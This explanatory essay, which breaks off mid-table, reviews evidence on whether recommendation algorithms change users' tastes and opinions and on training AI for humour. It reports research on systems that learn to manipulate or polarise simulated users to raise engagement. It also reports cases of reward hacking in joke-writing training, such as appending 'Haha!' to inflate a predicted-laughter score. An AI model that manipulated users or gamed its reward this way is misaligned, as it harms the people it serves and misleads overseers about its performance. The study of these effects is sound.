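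They also ran an experiment on Facebook's live video recommendations. They selected users for whom videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed, averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, which moved them down the ranking. Another 37,000 kept their usual recommendations. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos than the second. The first group's likes, comments and other interactions with videos of all kinds rose by up to 2%.

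The experiment is weak evidence of drift. Cutting a video's score to a tenth will obviously make it appear less often. The gap between the groups kept widening, which could mean that people were losing interest in the videos. But it could also mean that the system was recording fewer clicks on them and lowering its predictions, while people's tastes stayed the same. The researchers recorded what people saw and how they responded, but did not ask what they liked. Facebook's summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), describes "an overall positive effect on the user experience", but bases this on the rise in engagement.

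### Seven weeks on X

The evidence of lasting change is better in politics. In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this option to run an experiment without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest For You.

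The researchers could therefore compare chronological users who switched to the algorithm with those who didn't, and For You users who switched the algorithm off with those who kept it on. The table shows the differences between users who switched and those who did not, in percentage points.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
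| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second were. People who switched the algorithm on also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans tend to consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, their views moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with, how they felt about the other party, or their well-being.

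The researchers think this happened because the algorithm led people to new accounts, which they then kept following. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the For You feed than in the chronological feed, and posts from news organisations were 58% less likely. People who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of using it still follows accounts it led them to, so they keep seeing much of the same content.

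This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test all of it, because no participant had the algorithm switched on for seven weeks and then off again. The two columns describe different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently to new content for reasons the researchers couldn't measure. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference. The evidence about accounts is also limited, because the researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. A rise of 3.7 percentage points in a group half that size is about ten people.

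The experiment measured choices and political opinions, but it also provides a little evidence about entertainment. Posts from entertainment accounts were about a fifth more likely to appear in For You. Yet after seven weeks with For You switched on, entertainment accounts did not make up a significantly larger share of the accounts people followed. This is a limited measure of interest, since people may have enjoyed the posts without feeling any need to follow the accounts.

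### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier and better-known experiment, which found no effect on political attitudes over the three months around the 2020 US presidential election. In August 2020, Facebook and Instagram placed survey invitations at the top of American users' feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a chronological feed and left the others with the usual algorithm.

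People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* reports that Facebook users with the chronological feed also became less likely to engage with political content, such as by liking political posts. But on both platforms, people's views on political issues, feelings about the other party and political knowledge did not change significantly.

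However, taking an algorithm away from long-standing users is a poor test for lasting effects. Suppose years of recommendations had given Maya a taste for Korean dramas. If Netflix stopped recommending them for three months, she would still like them and could find them by name. An experiment that compared her with someone who kept the recommendations would find no difference in taste, because the change had lasted. The result would be the same if recommendations had never affected her taste, so researchers couldn't tell which had happened.

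Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, made a related criticism in an interview with Stars and Stripes (2023). She argued that by autumn 2020, thousands of users had already joined huge groups that would fill a chronological feed with potentially problematic posts. She also said Meta had introduced some of its most aggressive measures against extreme content before the election. Her first point fits Gauthier and colleagues' explanation of the results on X.

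The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Switching off the algorithm had no significant political effect in either one, and the X experiment also found no effect on partisanship or hostility to the other party when people switched it on. Switching it on did affect opinions about current events, but these may be easier to change. X's algorithm may also promote different content from Facebook's. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment, in which a browser extension changed even established users' feelings about the other party by moving hostile partisan posts up or down in their X feeds.

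### Twenty-three minutes of videos

A third set of experiments tried to change opinions by changing recommendations directly. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results from the YouTube-like site where people chose from videos recommended by different algorithms. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage for an average of 23 minutes.

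In the first three experiments, each person started with one video and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four options. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the options were split evenly between the two sides. The researchers then asked people for their views on the issue and converted the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

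The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the liberal share of the videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Much of this shift could happen without any change in preference, since people choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points because they had more videos from one side to choose from.

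People's opinions barely changed. In one of the three experiments, conservatives who were shown slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 points further to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 points in the same direction. The other effects on policy opinions were too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, people could not choose their videos, and some were shown a sequence of increasingly extreme ones. The University of Pennsylvania reports that these sequences did not make viewers more extreme.

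The videos themselves could persuade people. For moderates, starting with a liberal rather than a conservative video had a larger effect on opinions than the recommendations did. That makes it less likely that the surveys were too crude to detect a change. But the two algorithms differed by only one video in each set of four, and people answered the questions immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues say their results can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on a small number of especially susceptible people.

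### Taste in entertainment over years

Very little of this evidence concerns entertainment over long periods. The experiments on films, sitcoms, jokes and songs mostly measured what people said or chose in a single sitting. The experiments that lasted for weeks or months measured political opinions, or recorded what people saw and clicked. Spotify's two-week podcast experiment did track listening after the recommendations stopped, and the differences soon faded. None of these studies can show whether someone who has used Netflix or TikTok for ten years finds different things funny or moving because of the recommendations.

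To test directly whether recommendations change people's tastes, researchers would randomly assign new users to different recommendation systems for several years. They would then ask everyone to watch the same unfamiliar programmes, with no predictions or popularity counts on the screen, and say how much they enjoyed them. If the groups consistently enjoyed different programmes, the recommendations would have changed their tastes.

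Comparing long-standing users with new ones would be much cheaper, but it would not show whether recommendations change what people like. People who keep using a service for ten years probably liked what it offered from the start. They have also aged ten years, and their friends, families and the programmes available to them have changed.

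## Would a system trained for engagement learn to change its users' tastes?

Some tastes bring a platform more engagement than others, so a recommendation system could raise its score by shifting users towards the tastes that bring more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made this argument for years. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes the version in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that the way to get the most clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because the system can then show people items they are likely to click on.

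The drift described in the previous section could happen even if it did nothing to increase engagement. Russell argues that changing people can increase engagement, so training could teach the system to favour the recommendations that change them in the ways that increase it most.

Russell has made the claim with varying confidence. In his *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee, he wrote that theory and simulations suggest that systems learn to manipulate users through a long process of behaviour change. In his opening statement, which *AI Regulation* (2023) reproduces, he presented this as fact, saying that social media algorithms trained to maximise clicks "learned to do so by manipulating human users and polarizing societies". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because simulations can show only that a system could learn to do this.

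### Why changing someone can pay

The argument has three premises. First, what people watch depends on their state, which includes their tastes, beliefs, moods and habits, and this state can change. Second, recommendations can help change it. Third, training gives the system credit for engagement that comes after the change.

A system can get more clicks from users with predictable tastes because it can show only a few items at a time. Suppose Tom is equally likely to want a comedy or a documentary on any evening. A system that shows him one clip will show him what he wants half the time. If he came to want only comedies, it could do so every time and get twice as many clicks, although he might enjoy each comedy no more than before.

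Russell adds that people with extreme views and tastes are more predictable, so we should expect systems to push people towards extremes. He bases this on "common sense" and cites no data. But someone who watches the same baking channel every evening is also easy to predict. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect narrower tastes, extreme or not.

### A two-day example

Suppose Maya has mild tastes and watches six minutes of varied clips a day. She would watch an extreme clip for only four minutes today, but it would change what she likes, and tomorrow she would watch for ten minutes.

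| | Minutes today | Minutes tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied clips | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Extreme clip today | 4 | 10 | 14 |

A system with a one-day horizon picks the varied clips, and one with a two-day horizon picks the extreme clip. The second system needs only records in which extreme clips tend to lead to more viewing the next day. It can learn from these without being programmed to account for changing tastes.

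The extreme clip might not work. If it changes Maya's tastes with probability p, and she otherwise watches her usual six minutes tomorrow, the expected total is:

4 + 10p + 6(1 − p) = 10 + 4p

This is more than 12 only if p is greater than one half. A single clip is very unlikely to change someone's tastes that reliably. In the experiments on a YouTube-like site, 23 minutes of political videos barely changed people's opinions.

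If Maya's new taste lasts, a longer horizon makes steering worthwhile at a lower chance of success. Steering loses two minutes once and, if it works, gains four minutes on every later day. Over a week, it increases the expected total if the chance of success is above about 8%. Over 30 days, a chance of about 2% is enough. But if her new taste fades after a day, the chance has to be above 50%, whatever the horizon.

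*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) gives two reasons why a new taste might not last. Some users deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. The psychological theory of hedonic adaptation also suggests that people return to a baseline after a temporary change. The paper models these ideas mathematically, so it doesn't show how quickly real tastes recover.

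The system could also gain from a lasting change that doesn't involve Maya's tastes. If it leads her to subscribe to a channel today, she may watch that channel's videos tomorrow. The Effective Altruism Forum post gives a similar example and distinguishes introducing someone to a channel from changing their preferences. Similarly, in the experiment on X, people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to.

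*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that, under weak conditions, a system that maximises people's responses at the time can always gain by influencing them if its horizon is long enough. In the paper's example, a user called Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the system loses 100 points when it shows him the first one. But that video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100 points. After three videos, the system is 100 points ahead.

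They also warn that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people. For example, a system that counted only one evening of use could gain by making someone too agitated to put down the phone. If that person then avoided the app for a week, only a system with a longer horizon would count the loss.

### When a short horizon is not enough

In this research, an incentive is any behaviour that would raise a system's score, whether or not the system learns it. The word doesn't imply that the software wants anything. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the way engineers train the system keeps it from learning the behaviour. A one-day horizon normally hides the incentive to change Maya's tastes, because the system gets no credit for tomorrow's viewing.

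Krueger and colleagues tested whether such incentives stay hidden when engineers add a second layer of selection. They used a simple game in which software chooses to "cooperate" or "defect" in each round. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds a full point to the next. They trained the software only on its score in the current round, so it should always have defected, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

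The researchers then added population-based training. This method trains many copies of a program in parallel, regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth, and makes small random changes to the training settings. With a large population, the software often learned to cooperate. Always cooperating scores zero per round and always defecting scores −0.5, so the selection process favours cooperators, even though the training within each copy still counts only the current round.

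Even without the second layer, Q-learning, a common type of reinforcement learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore later rewards. Its current action was usually the same as its previous one, so cooperating seemed to go with higher scores. Engineers therefore can't assume that setting a short horizon will make a system behave as if the future didn't matter.

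Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Its software was built to predict which article each user would click on. Showing a user an article always made them more interested in its topic, and users were more likely to come back if the top article interested them. The service could therefore make clicks easier to predict by changing what its users liked or by losing users who were hard to predict.

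In 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Programs with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate programs without it, except below about 60% accuracy, where they caused less. The researchers had built the changes in interest into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can speed up such changes but not that real readers change this way.

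They also tested a remedy they call context swapping. It moves each copy to a different group of users at every step, so a copy that changes its users doesn't benefit from the change. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Tampering with simulated voters

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a system that looks further ahead. They call user tampering learnable if a system can affect users' preferences and would score higher by doing so. A system exploits user tampering if it makes recommendations that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

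Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a Q-learning system that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earned a point for every click. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. Each item from the other side raised a user's chance of clicking on items from their own side, up to 75%. They based this rule on research suggesting that opposing views can harden people's own.

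For roughly the first quarter of the session, the system tested how left-wing users responded to left-wing and centrist items. It then showed them mostly right-wing items, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it went back to left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists what they already liked, because the simulation offered no way to change them.

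Rough arithmetic shows why this could increase clicks. If the strongly left-wing user's preferences stayed the same, recommending only left-wing items would bring an average of 12 clicks. If seven right-wing items were enough to raise the user to the 75% limit, the system would get about 18 clicks in total, almost all of them from the remaining 23 left-wing items.

But a much simpler system earned about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck to whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training can produce a system that tampers with its users even when safer strategies would do about as well. The comparison is imperfect, because the simpler system also showed people some items from the other side, and some of its clicks may have come from polarising them by accident.

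Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is much more abstract than a real platform. They used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably finds the best strategy given enough training. The more complex versions that platforms use have no such guarantee, so they might miss an effective strategy that this one found.

Someone could also deliberately reward a system for steering its users. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated systems with rewards designed to encourage them to change users' political beliefs. Sparr did not aim to prove that anyone is doing this now, or that current systems could.

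### Estimating and penalising changes in taste

If a company could predict how a new system would change people's tastes, it could reject or retrain the system before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to make this prediction in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose, and use it to estimate each person's current tastes. The network then simulates, step by step, how those people would respond to a different system and how their tastes would change.

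The company also has to decide which changes in taste are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest starting with a few "safe shifts" that probably do little harm, then treating large departures from them as warning signs. They use two rough standards. In the first, people keep their initial tastes. In the second, people develop the tastes they would have had under random recommendations, which is meant to approximate how tastes change without a recommendation system.

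The researchers tested the idea on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, with most users starting near 130 degrees. They made users' choices more predictable when their tastes lay in two other parts of the circle, so a system could get more engagement by shifting tastes there. Users also tended to adopt tastes that suited what they expected to see.

The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, judged by three sets of tastes. Higher numbers are better.

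| Tastes used to judge the items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon, trained on all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. It moved most users' tastes into one small part of the circle. The short-horizon system moved them in the same direction, but less far. Training the long-horizon system to do well on all three measures kept the changes in users' tastes much closer to the safe shifts.

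The retrained system got about 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-horizon system and about 8% less than the short-horizon one, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company that values gains of a fraction of a percent is unlikely to accept such a loss voluntarily.

These results come from tests in which the researchers knew exactly how users' tastes changed. A real company would have to rely on the neural network's estimates. In the simulation, the network ranked the systems correctly but made the ordinary long-horizon system look less harmful than it was. It estimated that this system's items were worth 1.28 by users' initial tastes, when the true value was −0.08. The method also assumes that people choose between items in a particular way, and if they don't, the estimated tastes may be wrong.

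Random recommendations are also a questionable standard for how tastes would change naturally. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists other comparisons, including a chronological feed, a competitor's system or no platform at all. A person's tastes might develop differently under each. Some departures from the standard are welcome, such as when a news service corrects a false belief or a music service leads someone to jazz. A company that penalised every departure would discourage these too. Deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count is an ethical question that the mathematics does not settle.

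Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would benefit from changing users. They note that real settings may differ, and that how much manipulation happens in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell, who helped write the paper, cited it in his testimony the following year.

### How far ahead real systems look

The two-day example does not apply to many deployed systems because their horizon is too short. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says the industry commonly trains a model to predict whether someone will briefly engage with an item, then shows the item with the highest probability. X's published ranking score likewise counts only immediate responses.

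Switching to reinforcement learning is expensive and risky, according to *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a method for making the switch easier. The method counts rewards only within a single session, meaning one continuous visit. A system using it could learn that one clip leads Maya to watch for longer that evening, but would get no credit for what she watches the next day. The system that Google's engineers tested on YouTube in 2019 counted rewards over only a slightly longer period.

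Some companies now train for longer-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method used on several parts of Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images. The method's rewards are based on deeper engagement during a visit, signs of negative engagement, and whether people start using Pinterest for things beyond their established interests. In A/B tests, these rewards improved measures of engagement and retention.

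The reward for new uses is the closest of these to Russell's argument, because it explicitly favours recommendations that change what people do. But the reward is the same whether Pinterest created an interest or discovered one the user already had. Someone who saves recipes and then starts saving garden designs may have liked gardening all along.

*Impatient Bandits* describes another long-term method, by Maystre and colleagues, for recommending audio. One model predicts whether someone will briefly engage with an item, and another forecasts how strong a listening habit they will form with it. The researchers hypothesise that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction by helping people form such habits. A system like this could favour a podcast that someone will keep playing without much pleasure as easily as one they will gladly follow for years.

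### Whether the data are good enough

Even a system with a long horizon may not learn to change people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that a system may not act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training settles on a different strategy. The Effective Altruism Forum post makes a related objection to Russell, arguing that any gain from changing people would be small compared with random variation in their behaviour and with the gain from showing them what they already like.

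Suppose people's daily viewing has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and a certain kind of clip raises the next day's viewing by an average of six seconds. A randomised test would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual significance level. If the clip raised viewing by a minute, about 14,000 people in each group would be enough.

The largest platforms have enough users for either test. But to steer individuals, a system would have to learn the effects of many kinds of clips on many kinds of people. Its records can also be misleading, because the people who saw extreme clips might have watched more the next day anyway. Noisy data are therefore a good reason to doubt that systems steer each person precisely, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could learn a crude strategy, such as showing new users more of one category.

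### Steering that nobody designed

Companies also select systems through A/B tests, which could favour steering even when each system has a short horizon. Engineers release the version with the best engagement or retention over several weeks, then retrain it on new data and start again.

In the earlier example, suppose version A shows everyone varied clips. Because of a quirk in its training, version B shows one user in ten an extreme clip on the first day, which has a 50% chance of changing that user's tastes.

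| Average minutes per user | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Thirty days | 180.0 | 185.6 |

Version A would win a one-day test, but version B would win a 30-day test, with 3% more viewing. Managers who saw only the totals would release version B without knowing that it had changed people's tastes. They might reasonably think people were watching more because they liked the service better.

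This resembles the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied, but with much weaker selection. Their software compared 20 copies of the news program every ten steps, while a company compares a few versions over weeks and its engineers choose what to try next. A version that happened to steer people would also have to compete with versions that made better predictions. The comparison makes it plausible that a system could steer people without being designed to, but it doesn't show how common or how strong this would be.

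Companies could try a form of context swapping by frequently moving users between versions, so that no version kept the users it had changed. But this would make it much harder to measure which version keeps people subscribed, which is often the purpose of a long test.

### What a live test would have to show

No published study appears to have isolated whether a live system learns to steer its users' tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports the closest recent evidence, a randomised field experiment in which a temporary campaign showed people more of a category that the recommendation system had shown them little of. Their feeds stayed different after the campaign ended because the system had learned from their responses.

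The paper's explanation is that the campaign gave the system evidence about who liked the category, and the system then moved closer to preferences people already had. An outsider who saw people still watching more of the category might instead conclude that the campaign had changed their tastes.

A system could fill a feed with extreme clips without having learned to steer its users' tastes. If an extreme clip would hold a user's attention for seven minutes today and varied clips would hold it for six, a system that considers only today's viewing time would choose the extreme clip. That clip might still change the user's tastes, but any extra viewing that resulted later would have played no part in the choice. To find learned steering, researchers would have to look for recommendations that a system makes because of their later effect on the user.

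Researchers could adapt the long-term test of taste from the previous section by using two systems that differ only in their horizon. They would compare users' tastes and check whether the long-horizon system gave up some engagement at first to show certain items. They would also need to show that the change in taste accounted for the later gain in engagement, because the system might instead have gained by learning more about its users or getting them to follow more accounts.

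Only the platforms can easily run such a test. Russell told the Senate that company secrecy prevents the large-scale experiments needed to test his claim, and he called for laws giving researchers access. Outsiders can sometimes run experiments without a company's help, as they did on X, but that one was possible only because X let users choose between two feeds. Outsiders can't change how far ahead a system looks or see its training data. The lack of published evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think that platforms' systems have not learned to steer people.

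## What happens when an AI is tuned to make an audience laugh?

Comedians adjust their material to get more laughs, much as engineers adjust a recommendation system to get more clicks. They try a joke on several audiences, change the wording or order, and keep the version that works. Comedy is smaller and more familiar than a video platform, so it is easier to see how a measured response can differ from what people want.

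Pope, Stewart and Chew (2026), in *Timing structures in live comedy*, measured how much of a show becomes fixed. They compared transcripts of the same show on different nights and looked for runs of at least six words that matched exactly. The comedians were Sara Pascoe, who was near the end of a long tour, and Pierre Novellie, who was developing a new show (King's College London, *The science of stand‑up*, 2026). On average, about 40% of a Pascoe transcript matched another performance word for word, compared with 14% for Novellie. Only about 1% of the words in Novellie's show matched between February and August 2018, but 34% matched between the last two recordings. Some of the hesitations were also the same from night to night.

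Pope and colleagues argue that repeated phrases survive because they serve the comedian's purpose. That purpose need not be an immediate laugh. In every recorded show, Pascoe said "I want to be a good person" twice, at the start and end of one segment, to explain the reason for creating the show.

### What laughter measures

Most laughter has nothing to do with jokes, although it seems closer to enjoyment than a click is. The neuroscientist Robert Provine observed thousands of bursts of laughter on pavements and in shopping malls, and 80% to 90% of them followed ordinary remarks such as "I'll see you guys later," according to Edge. Speakers were 46% more likely to laugh than listeners, according to Discover's *What’s So Friggin' Funny?* People laugh to show affection, agreement or understanding (Scott, Cai and Billing, 2022, *Robert Provine*). People who kept diaries for Provine were about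 30 times more likely to laugh in company than alone.

Laughter is also contagious. Scott and colleagues give the example of the BBC cricket commentators Brian Johnston and Jonathan Agnew, who laughed so hard in 1991 that they could barely speak after Agnew made a mild innuendo about a batsman's leg. The joke was not especially funny, and the researchers suspect that each man was soon laughing mainly because the other was.

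Hearing laughter can make a joke seem funnier too. In a study that Smithsonian Magazine describes, people rated weak puns higher when laughter followed them, especially if it sounded spontaneous. Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues (2025), in *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, found a similar effect among 41 people who heard someone else laugh at jokes. The laughter may have added to their amusement, or it may only have shifted their ratings, as made-up predictions did in the earlier experiment with jokes.

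People can also be amused without laughing. In two other experiments by Mitschke and colleagues, with 40 people each, participants who tried to hide their reactions moved their faces much less but did not reliably rate the jokes as less funny. According to *Hearing Someone Laugh and Seeing Someone Yawn*, people who were alone when they watched clips of laughter smiled and grinned but almost never laughed aloud. A microphone might therefore record silence when someone watches a comedy alone at home, however much they enjoy it.

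### Choosing jokes for one listener

Jester, the joke website that supplied the material for that earlier experiment, used ratings instead of laughter. Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues explain in *Eigentaste* (2001) that visitors rated each joke by clicking on a bar with about 200 distinguishable levels. Jester's first version compared each new visitor with all the others. It crashed in December 1998, when news coverage brought many visitors, and stayed offline for several days.

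The next version needed much less computing. Every new visitor rated the same ten jokes, and the software reduced those ratings to two numbers that placed the person on a map of tastes. It divided the map into rectangles and recommended the jokes that people in the same rectangle had rated highest on average. By 2001, about 57,000 people had given Jester roughly 2.5 million ratings.

A reporter who tried Jester wrote in Science Notes' *Software engineers use a humorous approach to teach computers* that the jokes did become funnier, "at least initially". Jester had only 100 jokes and offered the most promising ones first, so its later recommendations were probably weaker.

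Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, built a robot that learned from laughs and smiles. It could tell three types of joke, pull faces, make sounds or combine these. After each punchline, software used a microphone and a webcam to estimate the probability that the listener was laughing and the probability that they were smiling. The average of the two was the robot's reward. The robot usually chose the kind of act it predicted would bring the highest reward, but 10% of the time it chose at random.

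Twenty-four students each watched two sessions of 25 acts, one with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose at random. Over both sessions, the two robots drew about the same amount of laughing and smiling. The learning robot did better only in the first session, when half the students watched each robot.

Weber and colleagues attribute this pattern to first impressions, because students who started with the learning robot stayed more amused when they switched to the random one. But those 12 students may simply have laughed more easily, which could happen by chance in such small groups. Some students also favoured the random robot in their answers, possibly because it varied its act more. Repeating whatever has worked may be a poor strategy in comedy, where surprise matters.

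### Laughter from a live audience

Jon the Robot, a small humanoid that performs stand-up, uses laughter to decide when to continue and what to add. Its creator, Naomi Fitter, is a roboticist at Oregon State University who also performs comedy. In *What's the Deal With Robot Comedy?*, Fitter recalls that audiences at Jon's first shows sometimes missed the start of a joke because they were still laughing at the previous one. Fitter programmed the robot to wait until the noise died down.

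Across 22 shows in the Los Angeles area, audiences found a joke-telling robot significantly funnier when its timing was good, according to Oregon State University's *Naomi Fitter and Jon the Robot*. In ten Oregon shows, the robot also estimated how well each joke had gone and followed it with a suitable line. After a joke failed, for example, it could add, "That joke kills at Best Buy", as Oregon Business' *The Analytics of Comedy* reports. These lines improved the response to individual jokes about 80% of the time but did not make the whole performance funnier.

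The robot's rating of a joke matched a human rater's only about 60% of the time. Fitter found that the mistakes could be entertaining, because a cheerful remark after a failed joke came across as sarcasm. Errors in measuring laughter therefore sometimes got the robot more laughs.

Laughter can also be used to test a machine's writing. Witscript, a joke-writing program built on an OpenAI language model, and a longtime writer for an American late-night show each wrote jokes on the same eight topics. Witscript's developer, who also writes comedy professionally, picked the program's best joke for each topic, and the human writer picked his or her own. A comedian who did not know which jokes came from the program then told four of each at two shows, to audiences of 35 and 15. The researchers measured the laughter by adding up its loudness over time, so a long laugh counted for more than a short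 one.

At the larger show, Witscript's jokes averaged 106 and the writer's 104. At the smaller one, they averaged 66 and 99. The joke that got the most laughter came from Witscript. Neither difference in averages was statistically significant, but with only four jokes from each side per show, the test could easily have missed a large difference. The experiment is good evidence that a program can write jokes that make a live audience laugh, but weak evidence that it is as funny as a professional. The researchers used laughter only to compare the finished jokes, not to train Witscript.

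### Training on another model's opinion

Training a language model takes thousands of reactions, far more than a comedy club can supply, so experimenters have used other models as the audience. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored jokes by Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training method compares each joke's score with the average for its group. If three jokes score 4, 5 and 9, the average is 6, so training makes jokes like the third more likely and jokes like the other two less likely.

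The experimenters first had GPT-4.1 rate Qwen3-8B's jokes only on how funny they were, and Qwen3-8B soon began repeating the same classic jokes. When they added points for originality, scores rose steadily, but the jokes turned into strings of absurdities, often with a "bonus joke" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded.

Next the experimenters asked GPT-4.1 for a single funniness score that took originality into account. Scores rose again, with the best jokes reaching nine out of ten, and many jokes were now about people being scammed by the devil. The experimenters restarted from an earlier copy of the model and got another high-scoring joke that they did not find funny. In another case of Goodhart's law, training had favoured absurdity, which nobody had asked for, only because GPT-4.1 scored it highly.

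No panel of people rated the jokes, so the judgment that they were bad comes from the experimenters and their readers. One reader reversed the reward to produce the least funny joke possible. The result was a joke about a dog who says he is "not a dog person", which the reader found funnier than the jokes produced by training for funniness.

*Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) provides better evidence about machine judges. Tikhonov and Ivanov asked a language model which joke in each pair was better, then compared its answers with people's preferences in three collections. The model agreed with people on 32% to 41% of pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

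Tikhonov and Ivanov did much better with a system that learned from people's choices. A language model compared the jokes on features such as wordplay and a clear punchline, and a simple statistical model learned how much each feature mattered to an audience. The system predicted 64% to 83% of choices in the collection it had learned from. But when it learned from Reddit votes, it predicted only 52% and 51% of choices in the other two collections, so it had mostly learned what one audience liked.

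They used this method in a joke-writing contest with human judges, generating 50 candidates for each task and choosing the one with the best predicted reception. Their entry came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. The ranking doesn't show how much the selection step contributed, but optimising for predicted taste evidently didn't ruin the jokes. The system chose from jokes that other models had written, whereas training repeatedly adjusted Qwen3-8B's joke writing to suit GPT-4.1.

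### Training on predicted laughter

Larson tried to reward humour in ordinary conversation without having a model rate it. The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, chatted with a partner model about office tasks such as sorting a supply closet. The partner sometimes joked, teased or complained, but the model in training had no instruction to be funny. A third model, the audience, read the conversation from the partner's point of view and calculated the probability that the partner's next reply would begin with laughter. This probability supplied the humour part of the reward. Other parts favoured replies that stayed on topic and did not repeat earlier ones.

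Larson measured changes in the predicted probability of laughter in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Each rise of one nat multiplies the probability by *e*, about 2.72. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply made it no wittier but raised the probability by an average of 6.36 nats, which multiplies it by about 580. A chance of one in a million would become about one in 1,700.

The audience model also gave higher scores when the partner had already laughed. Someone who has just laughed is likely to laugh again, so the model being trained was rewarded for laughter it might not have caused. This resembles the contagion that Provine studied, although here the effect came from a language model's predictions about text.

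Larson calculated a humour score between 0 and 1 by adding 18.4 to the natural logarithm of the probability of laughter and dividing the result by 18.4, counting anything below zero as zero. Certain laughter scores 1, and a chance of about one in 100 million or less scores 0. The table uses this score to compare the shortcuts with the effect of training.

| | Change in humour score | Probability of laughter multiplied by about |
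|---|---|---|
| Adding "Haha!" to a reply | +0.35 | 580 |
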